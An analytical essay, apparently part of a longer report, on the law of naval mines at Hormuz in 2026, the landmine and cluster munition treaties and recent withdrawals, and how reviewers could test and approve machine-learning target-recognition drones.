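By early September, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strike in the conflict. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that mentions only one confirmed sighting of a mine, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Yet insuring a ship against war damage could cost ten times as much as before the war, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. By the spring, the IMO had confirmed 21 attacks on commercial ships and ten seafarers'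 deaths, but those figures cover attacks of all kinds, so mines alone do not explain the cost.

Iran continues to claim mine strikes. Its Revolutionary Guards said that five tankers hit mines on 1 December and that the ships were breaking Iranian rules (Reuters, *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine*, 2026). On 4 December the Guards claimed three more. Nobody has independently confirmed that week's claims, according to Schuler's *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026). Naval experts were already sceptical in November (Stickings and Watkins, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, 2026). The United States maintains that the main routes are clear, but also says it destroyed Iranian sea drones on 29 November and 3 December as they tried to lay more mines.

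### The legal claims over Hormuz

Just Security accuses Iran of breaking the duties to take precautions, warn mariners and make mines harmless. These accusations must rest on customary law, because neither Iran nor Israel has ratified the Hague convention. A senior Iranian official has claimed that only Tehran knows where all the mines are. Assuming Iran laid the mines, its legal position is poor whether or not this claim is true. If it is true, Iran could have published the locations and chose not to. If Iran has lost track of the mines, it failed to keep the records that the San Remo Manual requires.

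Iran warned ships that they might hit mines, and it published charts of corridors through waters it controls. But it also threatened to destroy ships that passed without permission, and planned to charge $2 million per vessel, according to Just Security. A warning makes a minefield more selective only if innocent ships can take another route. In a strait with no other route, the warning can close the passage to everyone.

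In *The Closure of the Strait of Hormuz by Iran*, Deligiannis-Virvos (2026) argues that Iran may close the strait to its enemies' ships but must respect the passage of neutral ones. On this view, closing it completely with mines, without safe corridors, would be unlawful. Deligiannis-Virvos did not think Iran had closed the strait completely at the time, since it had let a few ships out.

Iran also disputes which right of passage applies. Most maritime states rely on transit passage, which a coastal state may not suspend or hamper. Tehran Bureau quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying in March that Iran applies "the innocent passage regime", under which a coastal state can act against ships whose passage it considers harmful. Iran has objected to transit passage since the negotiations that created it, so its argument has some legal basis. But the argument does little to justify the mines,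 because they can strike ships whether or not their passage is innocent.

The UN Security Council has struggled to respond. In April Russia and China vetoed a resolution on the strait, which Iran's ambassador called an attempt "to punish the victim" (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026). In May the United States and Gulf states drafted another, which demanded that Iran disclose the number and location of its mines and help remove them (Ruthven, *US and Gulf states draft UN Security Council resolution*, 2026). The draft also threatened sanctions (Lederer, *UN resolution proposal would hit Iran with sanctions*, 2026). Its demands on mines closely follow the 1907 duties of notice and removal.

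The Hague rules do not cover a state that falsely claims to have laid mines, although a false warning can empty a shipping lane as effectively as a true one. Letts points out that the UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force, so a threat to mine another state's waters could be unlawful even if nobody lays a mine. But that rule concerns whether a state may resort to force at all, and it gives a shipowner no way to find out whether the lane is safe.

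### A checklist of limits

A reviewer can apply the same requirements to a weapon that stays active without its user. Compliance has been uneven, and minelayers have often left removal to others. Britain swept the Corfu Channel, neutral neighbours took on clearance in the Black Sea, and the United States cleared the lanes at Hormuz. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a promise to clean up later unless the weapon also makes itself safe.

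| Limit | What to require | Who obeyed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The weapon becomes harmless after a set time, or once it breaks loose or its user loses control | Ukraine says it has used no free-floating mines since 2022, but whether its moored mines become safe if they break loose is unknown | Probably one or both sides in the Black Sea since 2022 |
| Place | Users keep it out of neutral waters and leave neutral ships a safe route | Ukraine since 2022, by its own account | The United States in Nicaragua's ports in 1984; Iran in 2026, according to its critics |
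| Warning | Users announce the danger area to everyone at risk, before the weapon becomes active if possible | The United States at Haiphong in 1972 | Albania in 1946; the United States in 1984; Russia and Ukraine since 2022, neither of which has published its danger zones |
| Records | Users log every position | No clear case among these examples | Iran in 2026, according to US officials |
| Removal | Users clear the weapon when the fighting ends | The United States in Vietnam in 1973 | Iran had promised to clear Hormuz in June 2026, but US forces cleared the main lanes |

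## Choosing between restriction and ban: landmines, cluster munitions and the record of earlier rules

States still rely on restrictions from 1907 for naval mines. They tried restricting landmines for less than twenty years before most of them banned anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or catches a tripwire.

Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, set the first treaty rules on landmines. It banned indiscriminate use and limited the laying of mines in populated areas. Armies had to record the positions of "pre-planned" minefields, but the protocol never defined that term, so an army that scattered mines during a retreat could argue that it had nothing to record. The rules also did not apply to most civil wars, which had produced some of the worst minefields, in countries such as Angola and Cambodia.

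When the U.S. Senate considered joining the CCW, it found "serious deficiencies" in the landmine protocol. It endorsed a plan to extend the rules to internal wars and to require a self-destruct device in every remotely delivered mine, meaning one that artillery or aircraft scatter.

States amended the protocol along these lines in May 1996. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that an army now has two lawful ways to use an anti-personnel mine. It can lay the mine in a fenced, marked and monitored area, where the mine may stay active indefinitely. Anywhere else, the mine must destroy itself after a set time and have a backup that deactivates it. Remotely delivered mines always need both features, since nobody can fence a minefield that artillery has just laid. UNODA adds that every anti-personnel mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary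 detector to find it.

### The reliability standard of 1996

The protocol's technical annex requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup self-deactivation feature, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain live after a month and up to 10 after four months. To get from 1,000 to 10, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that failed to destroy themselves:

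0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Showing that a mine meets this standard takes a lot of testing. Even if every mine in the trial deactivates on time, testers need a sample of about 3,000 to be 95% confident that no more than one in 1,000 will stay live. The protocol does not require such a trial or provide inspectors to observe one.

States could also postpone compliance by up to nine years for mines they already owned. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records a declaration by Belarus under this provision in 2004. That was a long delay, but the 1907 convention on naval mines had set no deadline for converting old stock.

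The standard limits how long a mine stays dangerous, but a mine that meets it can still kill a child the day after it is laid.

### Why most states moved to a ban

Restrictions required the most from armies when they were least able to comply. Armies had to maintain fences around minefields and post guards to monitor them, but the protocol excused them from both duties if enemy action forced them out of the area. Cheap mines without self-destruct devices also remained legal inside the fences, so factories could keep making them.

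A restriction is also difficult for outsiders to enforce. An investigator who finds a live mine in a field has to establish whether the area was once fenced, or whether the mine's self-destruct device was one of the permitted failures. Under a ban, the investigator only has to show that a party laid the mine.

The amended protocol was weak partly because of how states negotiated it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that every state in the CCW talks had to agree, including those that used mines most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Canada worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and a group of small and middle powers, outside the UN's disarmament bodies. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the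 Mine Ban Treaty.

Parties to the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they cannot make reservations. The treaty also has no clause like the one in the gas and naval-mine agreements that released all parties from their obligations once a non-party joined the war.

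Negotiating the ban outside the CCW meant proceeding without the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined it. All three did join the CCW's amended protocol, as did India and Pakistan. Their participation is the best argument for restrictions, but Russia's conduct in Ukraine weakens it. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Russia's extensive use of anti-personnel mines there since 2022 has caused thousands of casualties and contaminated vast areas.

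### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed legal

An anti-vehicle mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off, so most people can walk over it safely. A bus can set it off as well as a tank, but near a front line a heavy vehicle is more likely to be a military objective than a person on foot. Armies also valued these mines more than anti-personnel mines, because they stop armoured vehicles. If the ban had included them, many of the states that signed the treaty would probably not have done so.

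UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. A manufacturer could exploit the word "primarily" by claiming that its mine had some other main purpose, just as navies could exploit "sole object" in 1907. Austria declared in 1998 that the word served only to make clear that anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices are not anti-personnel mines. An anti-handling device is a fuse that goes off when somebody tampers with the mine. The Mine Ban Treaty removed "primarily" and stated the exemption for these anti-vehicle mines in full.

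The CCW states later tried to agree on separate rules for anti-vehicle mines. A 2006 negotiating paper held by UNODA lists the two most controversial issues as detectability and "active life", or how long the mine may stay armed. The talks failed, so the 1996 protocol still governs these mines. It requires self-destruct devices only in those delivered remotely, and only "to the extent feasible".

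### Cluster munitions and the smart exception

Cluster munitions, such as the Orkan rocket that hit Zagreb in 1995, open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. They endanger civilians during the attack because they cover more ground than most targets do, and afterwards because submunitions that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 followed the model of the Mine Ban Treaty. It bans use, production, transfer and stockpiling, but its definition leaves out munitions that meet all of these conditions:

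- They contain fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The Orkan, with 288 bomblets, falls far short of the conditions for the convention's exception. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for vehicles with their own sensors, meets them. The exception therefore favours weapons that choose their own targets, which makes them autonomous under the ICRC's definition. But the convention requires only that the submunition detect a "target object". It sets no standard for distinguishing an armoured vehicle from a lorry, so a reviewer still has to test for that separately.

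During the negotiations, some governments wanted a simpler exemption for submunitions with a low failure rate. The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, badly damaged their case. Tests had suggested that around 1% would fail, but *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), published by Norwegian People's Aid, examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and found that around 10% had failed. At that rate, a strike with 10,000 bomblets would leave about 1,000 unexploded instead of 100. Test ranges tend to be firm and level, whereas bomblets in a war land on slopes, in trees and in soft soil.

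The United States tried a numerical standard of its own. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline, because it did not have enough replacements.

Limits on failure rates also fail to protect people during the attack itself. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 through unexploded remnants. Perfectly reliable submunitions would have spared only the 117, or 11%. That share is higher where the fighting is long over. In Laos, every new casualty comes from a remnant of bombing that stopped more than 50 years ago.

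### The latest casualties

The total of 1,063 casualties is the third-highest annual toll on record, according to *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by Ukraine* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at nearly 240%. Ukraine accounted for at least 927 of the casualties. Civilians made up 87% of those whose status was known.

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84% of them were civilians. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war use mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people are returning to contaminated land. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. Neither figure includes the remaining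 44 people, presumably because researchers could not establish whether they had survived.

These totals are a poor measure of whether the treaties work, because neither Myanmar nor Syria had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and the count includes ordnance the treaty does not cover. The record of the states that joined is better evidence. Global Rift, citing the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

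### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the threat from Russia. Five states then left the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Poland's date must be right because it gave notice on 20 August 2025 and the notice period is six months, though the treaty's website gives 1 February.

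All five states gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, cited its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). The ministry said Finland would continue to support the treaty's humanitarian goals but wanted the mines available again.

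Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under Article 20 a state that is at war when its notice period ends must keep complying until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful, and several governments have formally objected. Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines. Article 20 is meant to stop states from abandoning the ban just when they are tempted to use mines, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

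Leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention was slow and public. The Convention's *Poland* records that the country had destroyed all its stockpiled mines by April 2016, so it had none to take out of storage. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines in early 2026, in cooperation with Finland. If the treaty had only restricted use, these countries could have kept their mines and changed their policy immediately.

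The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties in late 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162.

The cluster convention still has 112 parties. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), there is no confirmed case of a party using the weapon, though someone used it in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a party. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In August the US State Department told Congress of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 more cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

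### Why some weapons rules last

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) is the most systematic attempt to explain this record. Watts, an American military lawyer, argues that legal principles such as distinction are too vague to predict which weapons states will restrict, so he looks at traits of the weapons themselves. The most important is effectiveness. States have "rarely been willing to forfeit the service of a truly effective weapon", especially one that reaches enemies they could not reach before. In his view, this made aircraft and submarines hard to regulate, while gas and germ weapons were easier to regulate because they promised little advantage.

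In Watts's account, states also give up a weapon more easily before their armies have bought it and trained with it. The best example is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before any state had fielded one. The ICRC, which campaigned for that protocol, likewise favours banning a weapon before armies come to depend on it. Watts is more cautious and calls the link between deployment and states' willingness to give up a weapon "undoubtedly tenuous", since states are unlikely to field a weapon that plainly breaks the law.

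Like Watts, Dunley cites military value in explaining why the naval mine rules failed, but adds that states must be able to see whether others comply. Their ability to do so depends on how diplomats write the rule as well as on the weapon.

| Weapon and rule | Ground for the rule | Form | Military value at the time | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Mainly inaccuracy | Temporary ban, between parties only | Almost none for free balloons, but high hopes for steerable aircraft | Hardly tested, because the ban did not apply in either world war |
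| Gas shells, 1899 | Mainly poison and suffering | Ban on one means of delivery, between parties only | None yet | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Gas, 1925 | Mainly revulsion against poison | Ban on use but not possession | Disputed | Broken by Italy in Ethiopia in 1935–36; kept by the main powers on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War |
| Naval mines, 1907 | Danger to neutral and merchant ships | Restrictions with many exceptions | High, and cheap | Poor from 1914 |
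| Landmines, 1980 and 1996 | Harm to civilians during and after wars | Restrictions, with a reliability standard from 1996 | High for armies holding long fronts | Hard to check; heavy mine use has continued |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | The same | Ban on use and possession | Low for most members, higher for the states that stayed out | Good among most members until 2025; five have left and Ukraine has used mines |
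| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Wide scatter and unexploded remnants | Ban on use and possession, with an exception for a few sensor-guided types | High for large armies, lower for most members | No confirmed use by a party; one has left |

These cases give little support to banning weapons early. States banned gas shells in 1899, before they had any, and by 1915 the ban was worthless. The balloon declaration was just as early and never restrained anyone. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had been in arsenals for decades before states banned them, yet most parties have kept to those bans. The ban on blinding lasers has held, but it is weak evidence because no army seems to have wanted them badly. An early ban does spare governments the cost of destroying stocks and retraining troops, but it also requires them to describe a weapon nobody has seen in use, which they did badly in 1899.

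Effectiveness explains more of the table, particularly the naval mines. It explains gas less well, since Watts relies on the limited value of gas, while the armies of 1918 were firing more of it than ever. Effectiveness also varies from state to state. An anti-personnel mine works the same way in Canada and Finland, but only Finland expects to need one. The withdrawals are the clearest evidence for this, because the five states left after their view of Russia changed, while the mine and the treaty stayed the same.

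The same point weakens the argument that bans work better than restrictions. States that join a ban are usually those that can most easily do without the weapon, so they would have a good record even if the treaty had no influence on them. But the treaty has had some visible influence. Members destroyed weapons they had paid for, and the five states that decided to leave gave notice and waited six months when they could have broken the treaty in secret.

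A diplomat therefore has to ask which states need the weapon as well as how harmful it is. If the heaviest users will never give it up, a ban will bind only the other states, and its supporters have to hope that stigma restrains the heavy users. That hope was reasonable for landmines, which even the major holdouts largely avoided for years, according to Global Rift. Restrictions can include the heavy users, but only if outsiders can check compliance, and it is much easier to check a ban on possession than a rule about fencing minefields.

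States ended up with both a restriction and a ban on landmines. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still parties to the 1996 protocol. Finland may lay anti-personnel mines again, but any mine outside a fenced and monitored field must still be able to destroy itself within 30 days.

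## Reviewing an AI weapon for conditions its tests did not cover

The M85 bomblet failed to explode about ten times as often in southern Lebanon as it had on test ranges. Weapons that rely on machine learning have a similar problem when soldiers use them in conditions that differ from those in which engineers trained and tested them. This difference is called distribution shift, and it may cause a weapon that selects its own targets to attack the wrong vehicle.

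### How target recognition fails

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, label the tanks in them, and adjust the software until its output matches the labels. In flight, the software scores each object in the camera's view, and the drone attacks when a score passes a set threshold. The score depends on whatever separated tanks from everything else in the training pictures, which may include things the engineers never noticed. If most of the tanks stood on bare earth and most of the lorries on tarmac, the ground under a vehicle will affect its score.

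Bad weather mostly makes such a system miss tanks. Fog lowers the contrast, snow hides the outline, and a heat camera shows little when a parked tank is about as warm as the ground. Camouflage netting has much the same effect. Missing a tank is a military problem rather than a legal one. But the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for identifying a tank, which will also make the drone attack more things that are not tanks.

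Damaged vehicles cause a different error. A burned-out tank still has the shape of a tank, so the drone may attack it again while medics are pulling out the crew. The software would have identified the vehicle correctly, but it cannot detect that the people around it are legally protected because they are wounded or have surrendered.

Civilian vehicles that resemble military ones are a greater danger. A tracked excavator or a combine harvester shares some of a tank's size, shape and engine heat. If the test pictures came from a military training area, they may not include any harvesters, and a perfect score on them is little evidence of how the weapon would perform over farmland during harvest.

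A good score on one set of pictures may not carry over to another set that looks much the same to a person. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, even though the pictures had no added fog or camouflage. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how much a current weapon's accuracy would fall.

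A change in the traffic can also make a weapon dangerous, even if the software recognises each vehicle as well as before. Suppose the drone attacks 95% of the tanks it sees and 1% of the civilian vehicles. On a test range with equal numbers of each, about 1% of its strikes are wrong. On a road with 99 civilian vehicles for every tank, it would attack an average of 0.99 civilian vehicles for every 0.95 tanks, so slightly more than half of its strikes would be wrong.

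Something like this happened to the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but its batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a rare error was likely to happen at least once. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars.

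### Compared with balloons, mines and gas

Users of balloons lost control of where the weapon went, users of mines lost control of what set it off, and users of gas cylinders lost control of how far the harm spread. The table shows how the same questions apply to the tank-hunting drone.

| Question | Fu-Go balloon | Contact mine | Gas cloud | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines where it goes? | The wind | The minelayer, unless the mooring breaks | The wind, after release | The user, unless jamming disrupts its navigation |
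| What sets it off? | A device that runs out of sandbags | Any ship that touches it | Opening the valves | An object that the software matches to its target profile |
| How far does the harm spread? | Around the bomb, or as far as a fire spreads | Usually one ship | Kilometres downwind | Around the warhead, but every copy may make the same error |
| What can users measure beforehand? | Seasonal winds | Shipping traffic | Wind speed and direction | Error rates, in the conditions they test |

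The drone easily passes the test that Fu-Go failed, because a crew told to attack a different area would enter different coordinates. Unlike gas, its warhead does its damage in one place. Its resemblance to the mine is more troubling, because an object in the surroundings triggers the attack in both cases, and the user does not know in advance which object it will be. But a contact mine explodes under any ship, whereas the drone can let a bus pass and attack the tank behind it. That is a large legal advantage, provided the drone can still tell a bus from a tank where the army uses it.

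Wind is unpredictable on any given day, but people can measure its pattern over many days. Uchatius knew that the wind off Venice blew from the sea nine times out of ten. Weather services record fog, so a reviewer can find similar statistics for it. But no statistics exist for how often an enemy will hide tanks under a kind of netting that has not been invented yet, or for how the software will score tanks hidden that way.

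The errors of separate balloons were also fairly independent, so one coming down on a farm did not mean the next would. Drones running the same software can fail together. Suppose an army launches 100 of them and each has a 1% chance of a wrong strike. If the errors are independent, the army should expect one wrong strike, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all the drones share one model and see the same unfamiliar vehicles, they may all be right in 99 launches out of 100 and all wrong in the other. The average is still one wrong strike per launch, but the chance of 100 wrong strikes at once is now 1%.

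An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, whereas nobody could control the wind. It might capture a drone, study the software, and find a pattern of paint that hides a tank or makes the software classify a lorry as one. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the causes of failure, and concludes that autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. Tests without a determined opponent will therefore tend to overstate how well the weapon works.

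### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a wrong strike. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

A reviewer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. One wrong strike among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

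This reasoning assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers ran all 300 on ten days, and the weather on each day made every trial succeed or fail together, they would really have ten results, and ten clean results only show that the error rate is below about 26%. It also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose that 5% of uses take place in conditions the tests did not cover, and that the drone makes a wrong strike in 20% of those. The limit for all uses is then:

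(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 1.95%

The limit has nearly doubled, and about half of it comes from one use in twenty. More trials of the same kind would do little to lower it. With 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit for the tested conditions would fall to 0.1%, but the limit for all uses would still be about 1.1%. The reviewer would learn more from a few dozen trials in fog.

The 5% and the 20% are invented, and in a real review such figures would often be guesses. The next table shows how much the guesses matter when the limit for tested conditions stays at 1%.

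| Share of uses in untested conditions | 20% wrong strikes there | 50% wrong strikes there | 100% wrong strikes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |

A reviewer with no data about the untested conditions has no good reason to leave out the right-hand column. An enemy can also change the share in the left-hand column. If it learns which conditions confuse the drone and creates them in half of all encounters, the 1.95% rises to 10.5%.

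Testing every condition separately is hardly possible. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of camouflage, three degrees of damage and four kinds of surroundings make 240 combinations, which would require 72,000 trials at 300 each. Spreading 300 trials over 30 combinations gives ten for each, and with ten clean trials the limit for any one combination is again 26%. Simulation allows more trials, but a simulator contains only the conditions its programmers thought of.

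### What is known from the field

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are "already routine" there, but people still do most of the work. A typical mission with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack.

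The analysis gives no figures for how often the software identifies the wrong object, so a reviewer could not estimate an error rate from it. It is also inconsistent about how far autonomy has come. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret, because when a pilot picks the target, a hit tests the drone's ability to track a target but not its ability to choose one.

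Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that locks on to a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon. Its machine vision can still fail in the same ways as an autonomous weapon's, for instance if, in smoke, the lock slips from a tank to a passing lorry.

Weapons that do choose their own targets have a longer record, but in easier conditions. According to the ICRC, militaries have typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Years of good results in defending a ship against missiles are weak evidence of how software would perform over a village.

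The war also shows why armies want more autonomy. Jamming, hills and distance cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and without the link most drones crash or drift away. Software that can finish the attack alone solves this problem, but often nobody will be able to watch the attack or call it off. The drone may also destroy itself without sending back a picture of what it hit. Its users would then know little more about the results of their attacks than the Japanese knew about the results of Fu-Go.

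### The "blind firing" argument

The ICRC argues that some AI weapons are indiscriminate by nature, so that no careful choice of time and place could make them lawful. To aim an autonomous weapon successfully, the target profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must read the scene correctly, the software must respond to the right readings, and the munition must hit the object selected. If the software is too opaque for the user to understand, predict or explain its output, the user cannot know whether these conditions will be met, and the ICRC calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing".

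This is hard to answer if the software keeps learning after launch, because nobody has tested the version that picks the target. The ICRC expects such weapons to be indiscriminate. It reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms, whose behaviour users could describe only as probabilities based on "anticipated environmental inputs".

In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) agree that a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would "most likely be unlawful". But they found that states and experts disagree about what else the law requires. Some think it regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make certain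 judgements themselves. The report endorses neither reading.

People who hold the first view judge a weapon by its performance in the conditions for which an army approves it. The United States is close to this position. The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. In 2018 the American delegation told other governments in the CCW talks that automated targeting could reduce civilian casualties, for example by helping forces notice civilians and strike more precisely. The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that critics were confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of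 lawful ones.

Artillery supports part of this reply. Gunners don't need to understand the turbulence around a shell, because firing tables list how far it is likely to stray. The judges in Martić relied on such tables to condemn the Orkan at long range. Measured scatter should be good enough evidence for clearing a weapon too, so a reviewer should be able to approve an AI weapon whose errors are well measured, even if nobody can explain each of its decisions. The ICRC goes too far if it means that lack of an explanation alone makes a weapon indiscriminate, though its wording is ambiguous on this point.

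But a firing table applies only to the gun, shell and ranges that the testers used, and physics gives good reason to expect results to change smoothly between tested ranges. There is no similar assurance for machine-learning software, which may recognise a tank in light fog and in heavy fog but fail when the fog is light and there are sheep in the field. Performance data therefore support the American position only for the tested conditions. Outside those conditions, the ICRC's comparison with blind firing is much more accurate.

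Whether AI weapons save civilians depends on what they replace. A guided drone with a 2% rate of wrong strikes would be a great improvement on an Orkan rocket fired at a ministry from 50 km away. But if an army used the drone where it would not have risked firing anything before, every wrong strike would be additional harm. The benefit therefore has to be measured for each weapon and each use, whereas the American argument of 2018 was about what the technology could do.

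Both sides also have to decide whether unforeseen conditions belong to a weapon's "normal or expected" use. A reviewer can reasonably say they do, because anyone who sends a drone into a war should expect it to meet something new, even without knowing what. The reviewer can then ask what the weapon does in such conditions. If the drone breaks off its attack when conditions leave the tested range, its unpredictability outside that range matters much less. If it attacks anyway, the reviewer would have to approve behaviour for which there is no evidence.

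### Reviewing the tank-hunting drone

A reviewer would first have the army write down where and when it plans to use the drone. "Against tanks" is too vague to test. A usable description would specify the types of tank, the terrain, the worst visibility, the jamming, and how many tractors and buses to expect. Directive 3000.09 gives American developers a reason to be this specific. Before formal development begins, senior officials must verify that the design will complete attacks within a period, an area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask an operator before it continues.

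The target list needs a legal check as well as a technical one. The ICRC holds that users must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make while active would be lawful. This is easier for a tank than for a lorry, whose status depends on its use. A camera may recognise a lorry perfectly without showing what is inside. The reviewer should keep lorries off the list, however accurately the software identifies them.

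Testing should then concentrate on the edges of the approved conditions. Engineers can fly the drone in increasingly thick fog until it starts to miss tanks or attack tractors, and set the limit well short of that point. They should also test it on burned-out tanks and farm machinery, and have a separate team try to deceive the software. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use practical countermeasures, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Nobody can list unanticipated behaviour beforehand, but testers can leave time to investigate every odd result instead of dismissing it as a fault in the trial.

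The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and calls for more rigorous testing where an unintended attack would do more damage. This flexibility makes sense because mistakenly striking a school bus is much worse than mistakenly striking a decoy buoy. But it gives outsiders no fixed limit to check the result against, as the 1996 landmine protocol does with its limit of one live mine in 1,000.

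Suppose the tests show that the drone works on open ground in visibility above two kilometres, but confuses excavators with tanks near building sites. The reviewer could approve it for 30 minutes at a time over open ground, excluding villages. These limits should not depend on the recognition software alone. Such software can give a high score to something quite unlike its training pictures, so requiring a high score before an attack offers little protection against unfamiliar objects. A clock, a map and a separate measurement of visibility are much better at detecting that the drone has left its approved conditions, though the map may fail if the enemy feeds the drone a false position.

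After approval, somebody has to check whether conditions are changing. Waiting for wrong strikes to reveal a change is slow and harmful. If a move to a new region raises the error rate from below 1% to 5%, the army would need 59 strikes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and those strikes would produce about three errors on average. A single error would not prove much, because even at a 1% error rate, 59 strikes would have a 45% chance of producing at least one. The directive instead requires a monitoring system that can detect changes in the environment, the incoming data and the way troops use the weapon. Comparing new pictures with the training pictures could reveal unfamiliar vehicles before the drone attacks any of them, provided the pictures get back to base.

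A software change can undo much of this work. Engineers who retrain the drone to ignore excavators may also change how it scores buses, and the 300 clean trials were run on the old version. They can repeat those trials, but they also need new ones, because another pass is weak evidence if they have been adjusting the software until it passes the old ones.

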